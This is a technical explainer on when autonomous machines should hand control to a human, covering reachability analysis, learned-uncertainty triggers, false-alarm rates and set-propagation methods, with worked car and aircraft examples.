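# Reachability analysis and learned uncertainty as triggers for human takeover

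## What does a takeover trigger have to decide?

A takeover trigger is the rule that decides, at each moment, whether an autonomous machine keeps control or a person has to take over. Partly automated cars, fleets of warehouse robots with a few remote operators, and software agents that spend their owners' money all need one. Engineers build triggers in two main ways. One is reachability analysis, which uses a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings to compute whether some course of action would still rule out failure. The other is to learn from data how unreliable the machine's control software is in the current situation. The two methods can give opposite answers at the same moment.

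### The loop

A person is usually the most dependable backup but also the most expensive, so the timing of a takeover matters. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) describes a complete loop for robots that learn by imitating people. The robot acts under its policy, the function (here a neural network) that maps its observations to actions. At every time step, the trigger computes two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is high when the robot has little human behaviour to imitate, and risk is high when a learned estimate of the robot's chance of finishing the task is low. If either score passes its threshold, a human supervisor takes over.

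Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to what the supervisor is doing and the risk score has dropped below a second, stricter threshold. The two risk thresholds differ because, with only one, a score hovering around it would repeatedly switch control back and forth, and every switch takes up the supervisor's time. Hoque and colleagues express the supervisor's burden as the number of switches multiplied by the sum of the delay per switch and the number of actions the supervisor performs per intervention.

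In that loop the machine does the monitoring, whereas in the older arrangement a person monitors and steps in unasked. Roboticists call the two "robot-gated" and "human-gated". In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) give the usual reason for preferring the robot-gated kind, which is that constant monitoring is a heavy load on one expert and does not scale to a fleet. The levels of driving automation make a similar distinction. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up Level 2 in *Levels of Automation* as "you drive, you monitor", whereas at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. SAE, the engineering body that defined the levels, calls the machine's notice to the driver a "request to intervene" in its summary *Automated driving*. Designers of a Level 3 system must therefore specify what triggers that request, a decision that Level 2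 leaves to the driver.

Real systems often allow both routes. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, model authority as a switch with two positions, human and machine. While the machine has control, its request transfers control only if the person also acts. A person who tries to take control unasked succeeds only with some probability. Returning control to the machine requires both parties. In a related model, from *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the timing of an unasked takeover depends on how ready the person is to override. An alert operator steps in when the machine is doing slightly worse than a human would, while a tired or trusting one lets it continue. This result comes from the model's equations, not from measurements of real operators, but it suggests that the same trigger could be nearly redundant for an alert operator and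 the only protection for a tired or trusting one.

A trigger that fires at the right moment can still fail if the person does not know what they have taken over. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a handover should convey the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. The transfer also has to be explicit, because otherwise the person and the system may each wait for the other to act.

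### A car and an obstacle

The vocabulary is easiest to fix on a small example. A car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle.

The **state** is the set of numbers that describes the situation well enough to predict what comes next. Here two are enough, the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. (The running example in Wang, Cohen and colleagues' *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a race-track car, has five: two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate.) The **action** is what the controller chooses, here an acceleration *a* between −6 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s². The **dynamics** are the rule by which the state changes: *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the rate *a* + *w*.

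The extra term *w* is the **disturbance**, meaning every effect on the car other than the controller's inputs, such as wind or a slope. Suppose it lies between −1 and +1 m/s². *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also assumes in its monitoring problem that the disturbance stays within a known, bounded set. Any guarantee computed from the model no longer holds if the disturbance goes outside those bounds.

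The **failure set** contains the states the system must never enter. For this car, it is every state with *d* at or below zero. Designers can include any failure they can write as a condition on the state. Wang and colleagues include leaving the track and driving slower than 0.1 m/s or faster than 1.5 m/s.

A system can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. The **safe set** contains only the states from which some way of acting keeps the system out of the failure set whatever the disturbance does. For the car, that means full braking. In the worst case the disturbance cancels 1 m/s² of braking, which leaves 5 m/s², so the car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. Its safe set is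 therefore every state in which *d* exceeds *v*²/10.

At 20 m/s and 25 metres the car is doomed. Even with the most helpful disturbance it needs almost 29 metres. Between 29 and 40 metres the outcome depends on the wind and the slope, and a trigger built on reachability treats those states like the doomed ones, because nothing there rules failure out. (Reachability methods condense all this into one number per state, the value function, which is negative outside the safe set.)

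The **fallback** is whatever acts after the trigger fires: a person, an emergency controller or a plain stop. It may have less information than the normal controller. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* assumes that when learned perception fails, only a restricted set of measurements remains accurate. Stopping is not always safe. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a vehicle's fallback as a planned manoeuvre that has to stay safe until it reaches a safe end state.

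**Lead time** is the time between the trigger firing and the last moment the person could prevent the failure. If the car holds 20 m/s and the trigger fires at 100 metres, the person has 60 metres, or 3 seconds, before full braking must begin. If it fires at 50 metres, they have half a second. How long people need is a separate, empirical question. Some authors, including Gao and colleagues, measure lead time up to the failure itself. By that measure, the alarm at 100 metres gives 5 seconds of lead time, but in the last 2 it is too late to prevent the failure.

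The last moment at which an alarm is useful also depends on what the fallback can do. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation for robot arms that a neural-network policy steers using camera images and a written instruction. They saved the full state of the robot and policy at regular checkpoints, then restored each checkpoint many times to try different responses. They counted a checkpoint as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least one half. Of 66 failed runs of one policy, 14 contained a recoverable checkpoint when the robot could only continue, and 34 did when it could also run a short scripted recovery, backing off before trying again.

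Two kinds of error remain. A **false alarm** is a trigger that fires when the machine would have coped, and a **missed failure** is a trigger that stays silent before a failure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) identifies them with the type I and type II errors of statistical testing, and counts a false alarm per run: one firing at any step of a good run spoils that run. This makes low rates harder to reach than they sound. A trigger that checks once a second during a ten-minute trip makes 600 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of firing wrongly, about 45% of good trips would contain a false alarm. (Successive checks are far from independent in practice, which softens the figure.)

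False alarms are also hard to count in the field. When a person takes over and nothing bad happens, nobody sees what the machine would have done, so a prevented crash looks much like a needless interruption. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues find out by restoring a saved state and letting the machine continue, but this works only in a simulator.

### What rare failures do to an alarm

Suppose a car fails on 1 trip in 1,000, and its trigger catches 95% of failures while firing falsely on 5% of good trips. Over 1,000 trips it catches 0.95 failures on average and raises 0.05 × 999, or about 50, false alarms. That makes about 51 alarms, of which roughly one is necessary. The same trigger looks very different where failures are common:

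| Trips that would fail | Alarms per 1,000 trips | Share of alarms that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 140 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.2% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be necessary.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly unnecessary warnings. Published test results can therefore be misleading, since researchers tend to test on collections rich in failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results. At least 97% of its detector's flags are correct on a test set of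 language-model agent runs, but 87% of those runs fail. For the setting that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, the paper calculates that only 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

With the figures above, the trigger is worth using if preventing one failure matters more than avoiding about 53 needless handovers, as it surely does when the failure is a serious crash. Fewer false alarms are acceptable when failures do little harm. In the robot-arm simulations, a failed run wasted time until a time limit, while a needless stop meant a reset and a fresh attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that, under those conditions, even a detector that recognised every failure instantly would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs. The limit is this low even though failures were not rare in the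 simulations, with one of the policies failing on 66 of 481 runs.

The trade-off also assumes that the person answers the fifty-first alarm as promptly as the first. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a human-factors paper, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the automation's advice. It cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent. False alarms therefore also take away some protection against later real failures, and that loss is hard to put in a formula.

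### Two different questions

A reachability trigger tests whether, under a given model, some way of acting still rules out failure. A trigger built on learned uncertainty tests whether the learned policy is unreliable in the current situation. Either trigger can fire without the other, as the car example shows, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

In the doomed state, the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, 25 metres from the obstacle. If the policy learned from thousands of recordings of drivers braking for stationary vehicles, some of them far too late, this state resembles its training data. Five copies of the policy trained on different samples of the recordings will all choose full braking, which is the best action available. Their disagreement is close to zero, so a trigger that relies on disagreement does not fire, and the car hits the obstacle. The trigger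 may not have fired earlier in the approach either, because those states also resembled the training data. The reachability trigger would have fired by the time the car was 40 metres away.

Hoque and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in robot tasks. Moving a fork close to someone's mouth, or setting an object on a crowded shelf, may be familiar to the policy and still leave little room for error. Their trigger therefore uses both a risk score and a novelty score. The risk score is learned, so learned triggers include estimates of how likely the policy is to fail as well as measures of how unfamiliar the scene looks.

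Now suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s, 80 metres from the obstacle, down a street covered in confetti after a parade. The camera image resembles nothing in the training data, so a novelty detector fires, although the car needs only 2.5 metres to stop. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that pure novelty detectors fire on any new situation, including those the policy can handle. Their system raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations coincide with high uncertainty in the actions the policy proposes.

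*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) shows a needless call of this kind on a simulated robot arm. Five copies of a policy disagreed about the next movement just before a grasp, so the uncertainty trigger stopped the arm and requested help, although the arm could have finished the job safely. The paper instead proposes a reachability calculation that tests whether this particular policy, left running, will succeed without failing on the way. The standard calculation assumes the best possible actions, so it can classify a state as safe even when the policy would fail from there.

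Both questions are needed because the reachability answer is only as good as the model behind it. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and has 50 metres to stop, the calculation gives it 10 metres to spare. But if ice on the road limits full braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres. The reachability trigger does not fire, which is correct under its own model, while a novelty detector trained without icy roads might well fire.

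## How does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability decide when to hand over?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the stopping-distance rule from the car example to any system with a model. It assigns each state a value V, which is the smallest margin to failure the system will have from then on, assuming the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. If V is below zero, no course of action is certain to prevent failure. A takeover trigger based on this method compares V with a threshold.

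### A margin and a game

The calculation starts from a margin function *l*(*s*), which is negative inside the failure set and grows with distance from it. For the car heading towards an obstacle, *l* is the distance *d*. If a system can fail in several ways, each has its own margin, and *l* is the smallest of them. On the race track that Wang and colleagues use, the margins would be the distance to the edge of the track and the gaps between the car's speeds and their limits.

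A yes-or-no question can be replaced with a margin without losing anything. In his work on pursuit problems at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, Rufus Isaacs studied whether a pursuer catches an evader by letting the pursuer minimise the closest distance between them and the evader maximise it. The pursuer succeeds if that distance falls below the capture radius. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) explains that each side's best strategy for the distance is also its best strategy for achieving or avoiding capture.

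Reachability analysis treats safety as a contest between a controller and a disturbance. The controller chooses actions that keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, and the disturbance is assumed to make that margin as small as possible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller, and the other, which might do anything within its limits, is the disturbance.

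The opponent has a small advantage because at every instant it can respond to the controller's current choice, though it cannot foresee later ones. Wind doesn't actually react to steering, but the analysis allows for this because a guarantee has to hold against every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen action.

### Working backwards

In discrete time steps, the value obeys a recursion:

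V(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), max over *a*, min over *w*, of V(*s*′) }

Here *s*′ is the next state, which depends on the action *a* and the disturbance *w*. For each action, the calculation finds the disturbance that leads to the lowest next value. It then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest, and takes the smaller of that value and the present margin *l*(*s*).

The comparison with *l*(*s*) makes V account for failures during the period. Without it, V would be only the margin at the end, and a car that drove through a group of pedestrians would count as safe if it was clear of them by then. Bansal and colleagues distinguish two sets of dangerous states. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system to be in failure at exactly the final moment. The backward reachable tube, which is the one that matters for safety, contains the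 states from which it can force a failure at some point up to then.

Because V appears on both sides, the calculation needs a starting point. With no time left, V is just *l*. Each application of the recursion then adds one step of look-ahead. Take the car at 20 m/s, 38 metres from the obstacle, with 6 m/s² of braking, of which the disturbance can cancel 1 m/s². With steps of one second, the results are:

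| Look-ahead | Distance covered while braking, worst case | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 38 m |
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 20.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 8 m |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 s | 40 m | −2 m |
| 5 s | 40 m | −2 m |

With three seconds of look-ahead, the state seems safe by half a metre. By four seconds the car has stopped two metres too far along, so looking further ahead doesn't change V. V converges like this for many systems, typically after finitely many steps according to Hsu and colleagues, and the converged value covers all future time.

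For the car, the settled value is V = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is the deceleration available under the worst disturbance. At 20 m/s with the full 6 m/s², V reaches zero 33.3 metres from the obstacle. If the disturbance can cancel 1 m/s², the boundary moves out to 40 metres, and if it can cancel 1.5 m/s², to 44.4 metres. Wider disturbance bounds extend the guarantee to more situations, but the car then brakes sooner than it usually needs to. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, calls this the trade-off between conservativeness and performance.

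Braking is not always the best action. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, study a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow and can either stop before the junction or clear it before the light turns red. Their example has 4 seconds of yellow, a 10-metre junction, braking of 4 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a speed limit of 24 m/s. With those figures, a car at 20 m/s can stop if it is at least 50 metres away and can get across if it is at most 82 metres away. One of the two always works, and the maximum over actions finds it. (If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, as the paper assumes, neither works between 76 and 80 metres.)

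### The continuous equation

Real cars do not move in one-second steps. As the step shrinks towards zero, the recursion turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which Akametalu writes in this form:

0 = min{ *l*(*s*) − V(*s*, *t*), ∂V/∂*t* + max over *a*, min over *w*, of ∇V · *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) }

V(*s*, *T*) = *l*(*s*)

The terms are easier to follow one at a time:

- *l*(*s*) − V(*s*, *t*) is the present margin minus the value. It cannot be negative, because the smallest margin from now on is at most the present one. It is zero when the present is the most dangerous moment.
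- *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is the dynamics, the rate at which each state variable changes. For the car, distance changes at the rate −*v* and speed at the rate *a* + *w*.
- ∇V is the gradient, which lists how much V changes per unit of each state variable. Multiplied by *f*, it gives the rate at which V changes as the system moves.
- ∂V/∂*t* is the change in V that comes from having less time left. It disappears once V has settled.
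- V(*s*, *T*) = *l*(*s*) is the starting point, the first row of the table. At the final time *T*, the value is just the margin.

The smaller of the two terms in braces must be zero, so at every state either the present margin is the smallest the system will have, or V stays constant along the path that results from the best action and the worst disturbance.

The car's formula passes this test. V rises by one metre for each extra metre of distance and falls by *v*/*b* metres for each extra metre per second of speed. Under worst-case full braking, the shrinking distance lowers V at the rate *v*, and the falling speed raises it at the rate (*v*/*b*) × *b* = *v*. These cancel, so V stays constant until the car stops. If the car instead holds 20 m/s, V falls by 20 metres every second, so the lead time is V divided by the speed.

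The equation also supplies the fallback action, which is the one that achieves the maximum. Since the car's V falls as its speed rises, that action is braking as hard as possible. For a system that can also steer, the gradient of V determines the right combination of steering and braking at each state.

The undiscounted recursion has more than one solution. A value of −1,000 in every state also satisfies it, provided no margin is lower than that, so a calculation has to start from *l* to reach the right answer. Discounting, which shrinks later margins without changing their sign, leaves only one solution. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove that with a discount the recursion and the continuous equation have the same solution, in a setting without disturbances. This matters mostly for neural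 networks that learn V from samples, which engineers use when there are so many state variables that an exact calculation on a grid would take too much computation.

### Acting only at the boundary

The simplest way to use V is the "least restrictive" rule. The normal policy controls the system while V is positive, and the fallback action replaces its choice when V reaches zero. For systems that act in steps, Hsu and colleagues give a version that looks one step ahead. It overrides the proposed action if V would be negative in the worst next state that action could lead to.

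Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, the best policy under such a filter performs as well as the best safe policy, because the filter blocks only actions that could immediately take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The normal policy therefore needs no safety features of its own. Akametalu uses the rule to let a small quadrotor helicopter learn a flight controller by trial and error, with the safe controller taking over only at the boundary of the safe set.

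The rule suits an automatic fallback better than a human one. At V = 0, only the optimal action is certain to work, and it has to begin at once. Control can also switch back and forth if the normal policy keeps moving the system towards the boundary. Wang and colleagues warn that this can cause erratic motion, and a person would find the repeated handovers intolerable.

Setting the threshold above zero gives the person more time to respond and keeps the guarantee. Akametalu proves that for any *c* ≥ 0, the controller can keep the system among the states where V is at least *c*. If the trigger fires at V = 10 metres and full braking follows at once, the car stops at least 10 metres short of the obstacle. The *c* needed for a human takeover depends on how long people take to respond.

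But the guarantee holds only for the computed action, and a person may do something else. A driver who takes over 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, even with no disturbance. To cover such drivers, the designer has to compute V with the braking they use.

People who watch robots seem to apply a similar rule. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, model a supervisor who steps in when an imagined value function falls to some personal margin. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will intervene too early, even if the robot's own safety boundary is correct and it would have avoided the obstacle. McPherson and colleagues estimated each supervisor's imagined value function from where that person intervened, and made the robots stay inside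 the person's safe set as well as the robots' own. In a user study, this significantly reduced needless interventions compared with an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.0328).

### Could anything save it, or will this policy fail?

V as defined so far is a best-effort value. The policy-conditioned value, written Vπ, instead measures what happens if the present policy stays in control. Its recursion has no maximum, because the policy has already fixed the action:

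Vπ(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), min over *w* of Vπ(*s*′) }

Suppose the car's policy always brakes at 3 m/s², and the disturbance can cancel 1 m/s² of that. In the worst case, the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 80 metres from the obstacle, Vπ is −20 metres while V is +40 metres. The policy may hit the obstacle, but full braking would still stop the car at least 40 metres short of it.

Jeong and colleagues also require the policy to reach its goal. In the sign convention used here, their recursion is Vπ(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), max{ *r*(*s*), Vπ(*s*′) } }, where *r* is zero or more once the robot has reached the goal. The value is negative if the policy fails on the way or never arrives. They assume no disturbance and approximate Vπ with a neural network.

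In one simulation by Jeong and colleagues, a vehicle had learned from demonstrations to drive through a narrow passage to three places. When asked to go to a fourth, it would have hit a wall, although it could have safely reached a nearby alternative goal. A best-effort trigger would not fire in such a state until the vehicle had used up its room to manoeuvre. The team reports that its method detected failures 25% more accurately than methods that used only the policy's uncertainty about its next actions.

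The policy-conditioned value, Vπ, is the better trigger for calling a person because it gives the earliest warning the model allows. Vπ already accounts for the worst future margin, so it never falls while the policy runs and the system behaves as modelled. It can turn negative only when something new happens, such as an obstacle appearing. The best-effort value stays positive while a bad policy uses up the margin, and reaches zero when almost nothing can be done.

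The best-effort value is still useful as the deadline. For the gently braking car at 20 m/s, the system should call the human if the obstacle appears less than 100 metres away, and full braking must begin while at least 40 metres remain. If the fallback is an automatic controller that can carry out the computed action immediately, the best-effort value is enough by itself, because the controller takes over before the policy's mistake can do harm.

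The policy-conditioned value has drawbacks too. Engineers have to recompute it whenever they retrain the policy, while V depends only on the machine and its surroundings. The model also has to predict what the policy will observe, which is hard if the policy works from camera images.

### What the proof covers

If V is positive at the start and the fallback action begins in time, the system stays out of the failure set for any disturbance within its bounds. This guarantee rests on several assumptions. Hsu and colleagues point out that such guarantees only establish conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures, in reply to the complaint that the guarantees promise "absolute safety".

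The first condition is that the dynamics are correct, including the limits on what the controller can do. Designers can allow for model errors by widening the disturbance bounds, since a large enough disturbance can account for any behaviour. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. Such a model is never wrong, but V is negative everywhere, so the trigger always fires.

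The disturbance must also stay within its bounds, but Akametalu proves that this is necessary only at the boundary where the safe controller acts. If a gust exceeds the bounds while the car is 200 metres from the obstacle, the guarantee still holds, provided the disturbance is back within them by the time the car reaches that boundary.

The basic theory also assumes that the controller has an exact measurement of the state. If the car's speed reading may be off by 1 m/s and its distance reading by 2 metres, a cautious trigger must allow for the worst combination of errors. At a reading of 20 m/s, the car may be travelling at 21 m/s and need 44.1 metres to stop, so the trigger should fire at a distance reading of 46.1 metres instead of 40. This correction works because full braking is the right action for every state within the error range. When different possible states call for different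 actions, the controller has to plan for the whole set of states.

Finally, the failure set must be complete. The car's failure set contains only collisions with the obstacle ahead, so V ignores traffic behind the car, and the fallback will brake as hard as it can even if a lorry is following closely.

The theorems that connect the sign of V with safety also needed correction. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that standard versions omit two conditions. The failure set must include its boundary, and the motions that the disturbance can cause must form a range without gaps. In one of their counterexamples, the disturbance can push at full strength left or right but cannot be zero, and V is exactly zero at a state from which the controller can escape. When both conditions hold, a state with V = 0 counts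 as unsafe, as with the car that stops with its bumper touching the obstacle. Hirsch and colleagues say that the issue need not immediately concern practitioners, and a trigger with a positive threshold avoids the V = 0 case anyway.

### Landing an aircraft with two pilots at the controls

Aviation researchers applied these calculations early on. Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues computed safe sets for the descent, flare and touchdown of an automatic landing, using a simplified model of a DC-9 airliner. Matni and Oishi took up the harder problem of a human pilot and an autopilot both acting on the aircraft in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, presented in 2008.

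The 1994 Airbus A300 accident at Nagoya motivated their work. During a manual approach, the crew accidentally triggered an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Unaware of this, they pushed the nose down with the elevators while the automation moved the horizontal stabiliser to push it up. When the crew gave up on the landing and pulled up manually, their command added to the stabiliser's effect. The aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

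The obvious way to analyse shared control is to treat the pilot as a disturbance. Matni and Oishi found this too pessimistic to be useful, since in an earlier go-around problem it would have led to the advice never to land. They instead calculated three safe sets, each with a different assumption about the pilot:

| Assumption about the pilot | Name of the set | What it means for control |
|---|---|---|
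| Works against the autopilot, using up to 25% of the normal range of commands | Safe | The autopilot copes even with an unhelpful pilot |
| Hands off | Marginally safe | The autopilot copes if the pilot does not interfere |
| Helps, using the full range | Recoverably safe | Outside the marginally safe set, the pilot has to act |

Each set contains the one above it. A simpler example, from Matni and Oishi's follow-up paper *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (2009), shows why. An object must stay within 5 units of a centre point, and it is 4 units out, moving outwards at a speed of 3. The automation can brake at 3, so the object needs 1.5 units to stop but has only 1. If a person adds another 3 of braking, it stops in 0.75 units. The state is therefore recoverably safe but not marginally safe, and the person has to step in.

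These sets come close to a complete takeover rule. In the 2008 model the autopilot follows a fixed control law, so the hands-off calculation is policy-conditioned. Outside the marginally safe set, the autopilot will fail if left alone. The calculation with a helpful pilot is best-effort, and the edge of its set is the deadline for the pilot's help. Matni and Oishi proposed showing the crew which region the aircraft is in and which commands are permitted or required there.

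The analysis shows that after the crew returned to manual control, they had the same range of commands as before, but because the stabiliser was still set for a climb, part of that range could now take the aircraft outside its safe flight envelope. This result comes from a simplified model that combines the A300's control modes with aerodynamic data for a DC-8. The model also assumes that a pilot who needs to help does so immediately and correctly, which the confused crew at Nagoya could not do.

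## How does set propagation decide when to hand over?

Set propagation works in the opposite direction from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from the machine's current state and computes the forward reachable set, which is every state the machine could be in over the next few seconds. The trigger fires if that set touches the failure set within a chosen horizon.

### One cycle of the trigger

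The calculation starts from a set of possible states because sensors are inexact. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe observers that carry forward every state that was possible at the previous step and discard those that the new reading rules out. The calculation then uses the system's dynamics to move the remaining set one time step ahead, enlarges it to cover every possible effect of the disturbance, and repeats these two steps up to the horizon.

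Suppose the car approaching an obstacle in the earlier example has sensors that put the distance at 98 to 102 metres and the speed at 19 to 21 m/s. The policy holds the car's speed, and the disturbance can speed the car up or slow it down by 1 m/s².

| Time ahead | Possible distances to the obstacle | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 98 to 102 m | 4 m |
| 1 s | 76.5 to 83.5 m | 7 m |
| 2 s | 54 to 66 m | 12 m |
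| 3 s | 30.5 to 49.5 m | 19 m |
| 4 s | 6 to 34 m | 28 m |
| 5 s | −19.5 to 19.5 m | 39 m |

The set first touches the obstacle after 4.2 seconds, so a trigger with a 5-second horizon fires now and one with a 4-second horizon does not. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings, but it also widens the set, which causes more false alarms.

The lead time is shorter than the horizon because the car needs room to brake. Ignoring measurement errors, the lead time is *h* − *v*/(2*b*), where *h* is the horizon, *v* is the car's steady speed and *b* is its braking deceleration. With 5 m/s² of braking, a 5-second horizon leaves the person 3 seconds at 20 m/s and 2 seconds at 30 m/s.

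This trigger follows the present policy, so it resembles the policy-conditioned value Vπ. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) review such systems in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* and describe a second test, which fires if the machine might leave the region from which its backup controller can recover. They point out that a calculation repeated in each cycle can be less conservative because it only has to cover the present situation. But it must finish within the control period, or the machine has no verified answer.

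The exact forward set usually cannot be computed. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a state is reachable. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set does not overlap the failure set, the machine cannot fail within the horizon, provided that the model and the disturbance bounds are right. Any overlap may consist only of unreachable states, so over-approximation can cause false alarms but not missed failures. Much of the research on set propagation is about making the sets tighter.

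### Boxes, zonotopes and wrapping

The simplest way to represent a set is to give an interval for each state variable, such as 98 to 102 metres and 19 to 21 m/s. Together the intervals form a box with sides parallel to the axes. A box takes little memory, but it cannot represent relationships between variables, such as a faster car also being nearer to the obstacle.

A zonotope can. It consists of a centre *c* and a list of vectors called generators, *g*₁ to *g*ₚ:

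Z = { *c* + α₁*g*₁ + … + αₚ*g*ₚ, with every α between −1 and 1 }

Each generator represents one source of uncertainty, and its α gives the size and direction of the error from that source. The car's starting set has centre (100, 20) and generators (2, 0) for the distance error and (0, 1) for the speed error.

Set propagation mostly needs two operations, and both are easy on zonotopes:

- A linear map *M*, which can stretch, rotate or shear the set, acts on the centre and on each generator separately. The result has the centre *Mc* and the generators *Mg*₁ to *Mg*ₚ.
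- The sum of two sets contains every point of one added to every point of the other. Its centre is the sum of the two centres, and its generators are both lists joined together.

One second at constant speed turns (*d*, *v*) into (*d* − *v*, *v*). The centre moves to (80, 20), the first generator stays at (2, 0), and the second becomes (−1, 1), because a car going 1 m/s faster than expected is now also 1 metre nearer. If the disturbance is constant during that second, it adds a third generator, (−0.5, 1). The set therefore extends 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 metres in distance on either side of 80, as in the table.

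Boxes would have given the same distances for this car, because the nearest possible car is also the fastest. They do much worse when the dynamics rotate the set, as happens with a weight bouncing on a spring if one plots its position against its suitably scaled speed. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give the simplest case. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step has to start from that whole box, so the width grows by √2 again. This repeated growth is called the **wrapping effect**. After eight steps, when the square has made a full turn, the box is 16 times too wide.

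Smaller steps make the overestimate worse. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times too wide after a full turn. A zonotope avoids this problem because its two generators turn with the square and return to their original positions after eight steps of 45 degrees.

Every step adds generators to a zonotope to account for the disturbance, so programs replace the long list with a shorter one whose zonotope encloses the original set. A common method puts a box around the surplus generators, which brings back the wrapping effect. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, combine this with a second method, which stretches some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus. Their program chooses between the two for each generator by estimating which will cause less growth in the next step. It produced tighter sets in almost all their tests on nonlinear systems and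 took about 10% longer on average than the best single method. In some runs, the sets from older methods grew so large that the calculation failed.

For linear dynamics that do not change over time, Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid wrapping altogether. The program propagates the initial set and each new disturbance separately and adds them only at the end, so it never applies the map to a growing list.

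### Nonlinear dynamics and neural policies

A linear map can describe a car braking in a straight line, but not one that steers. The forward speed of a robot moving at 10 m/s is 10 cos θ, where θ is its heading relative to the road. Programs usually replace this curve with a straight line near the centre of the set, then add a set large enough to cover the error. Here the straight line gives a constant speed of 10 m/s. If the heading is known to within 10 degrees, the position error after one second is at most 0.15 metres. If it is known only to within 40 degrees, the error can reach 2.3 metres, about fifteen times as much for four times the uncertainty. A larger set produces a larger error, which enlarges the set again.

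Splitting the set into smaller pieces keeps the errors down, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Curved shapes such as Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that covers the polynomial's error, can also help. Jäger and colleagues warn that errors still accumulate, so the fallback takes over too early, and that tight calculations for nonlinear systems are typically too slow to run during operation. Their design computes in advance where the backup controller can recover, and only selects the relevant region while the robot is moving. That check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

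Neural policies add more looseness because the calculation needs bounds on the policy's actions over the whole set of states, and simple bounds lose the link between each state and its action. Suppose a robot is up to 1 metre to either side of its line, and its policy corrects half the error at every step. The true range shrinks to half a metre on either side after one step. But if the calculation uses only the fact that the correction is at most half a metre in either direction, it includes the case where a robot 1 metre to the right moves half a metre further right, and the range grows to 1.5 metres on either side. After five steps, the true range is 3 centimetres on either side, and the computed range is 7.6 metres.

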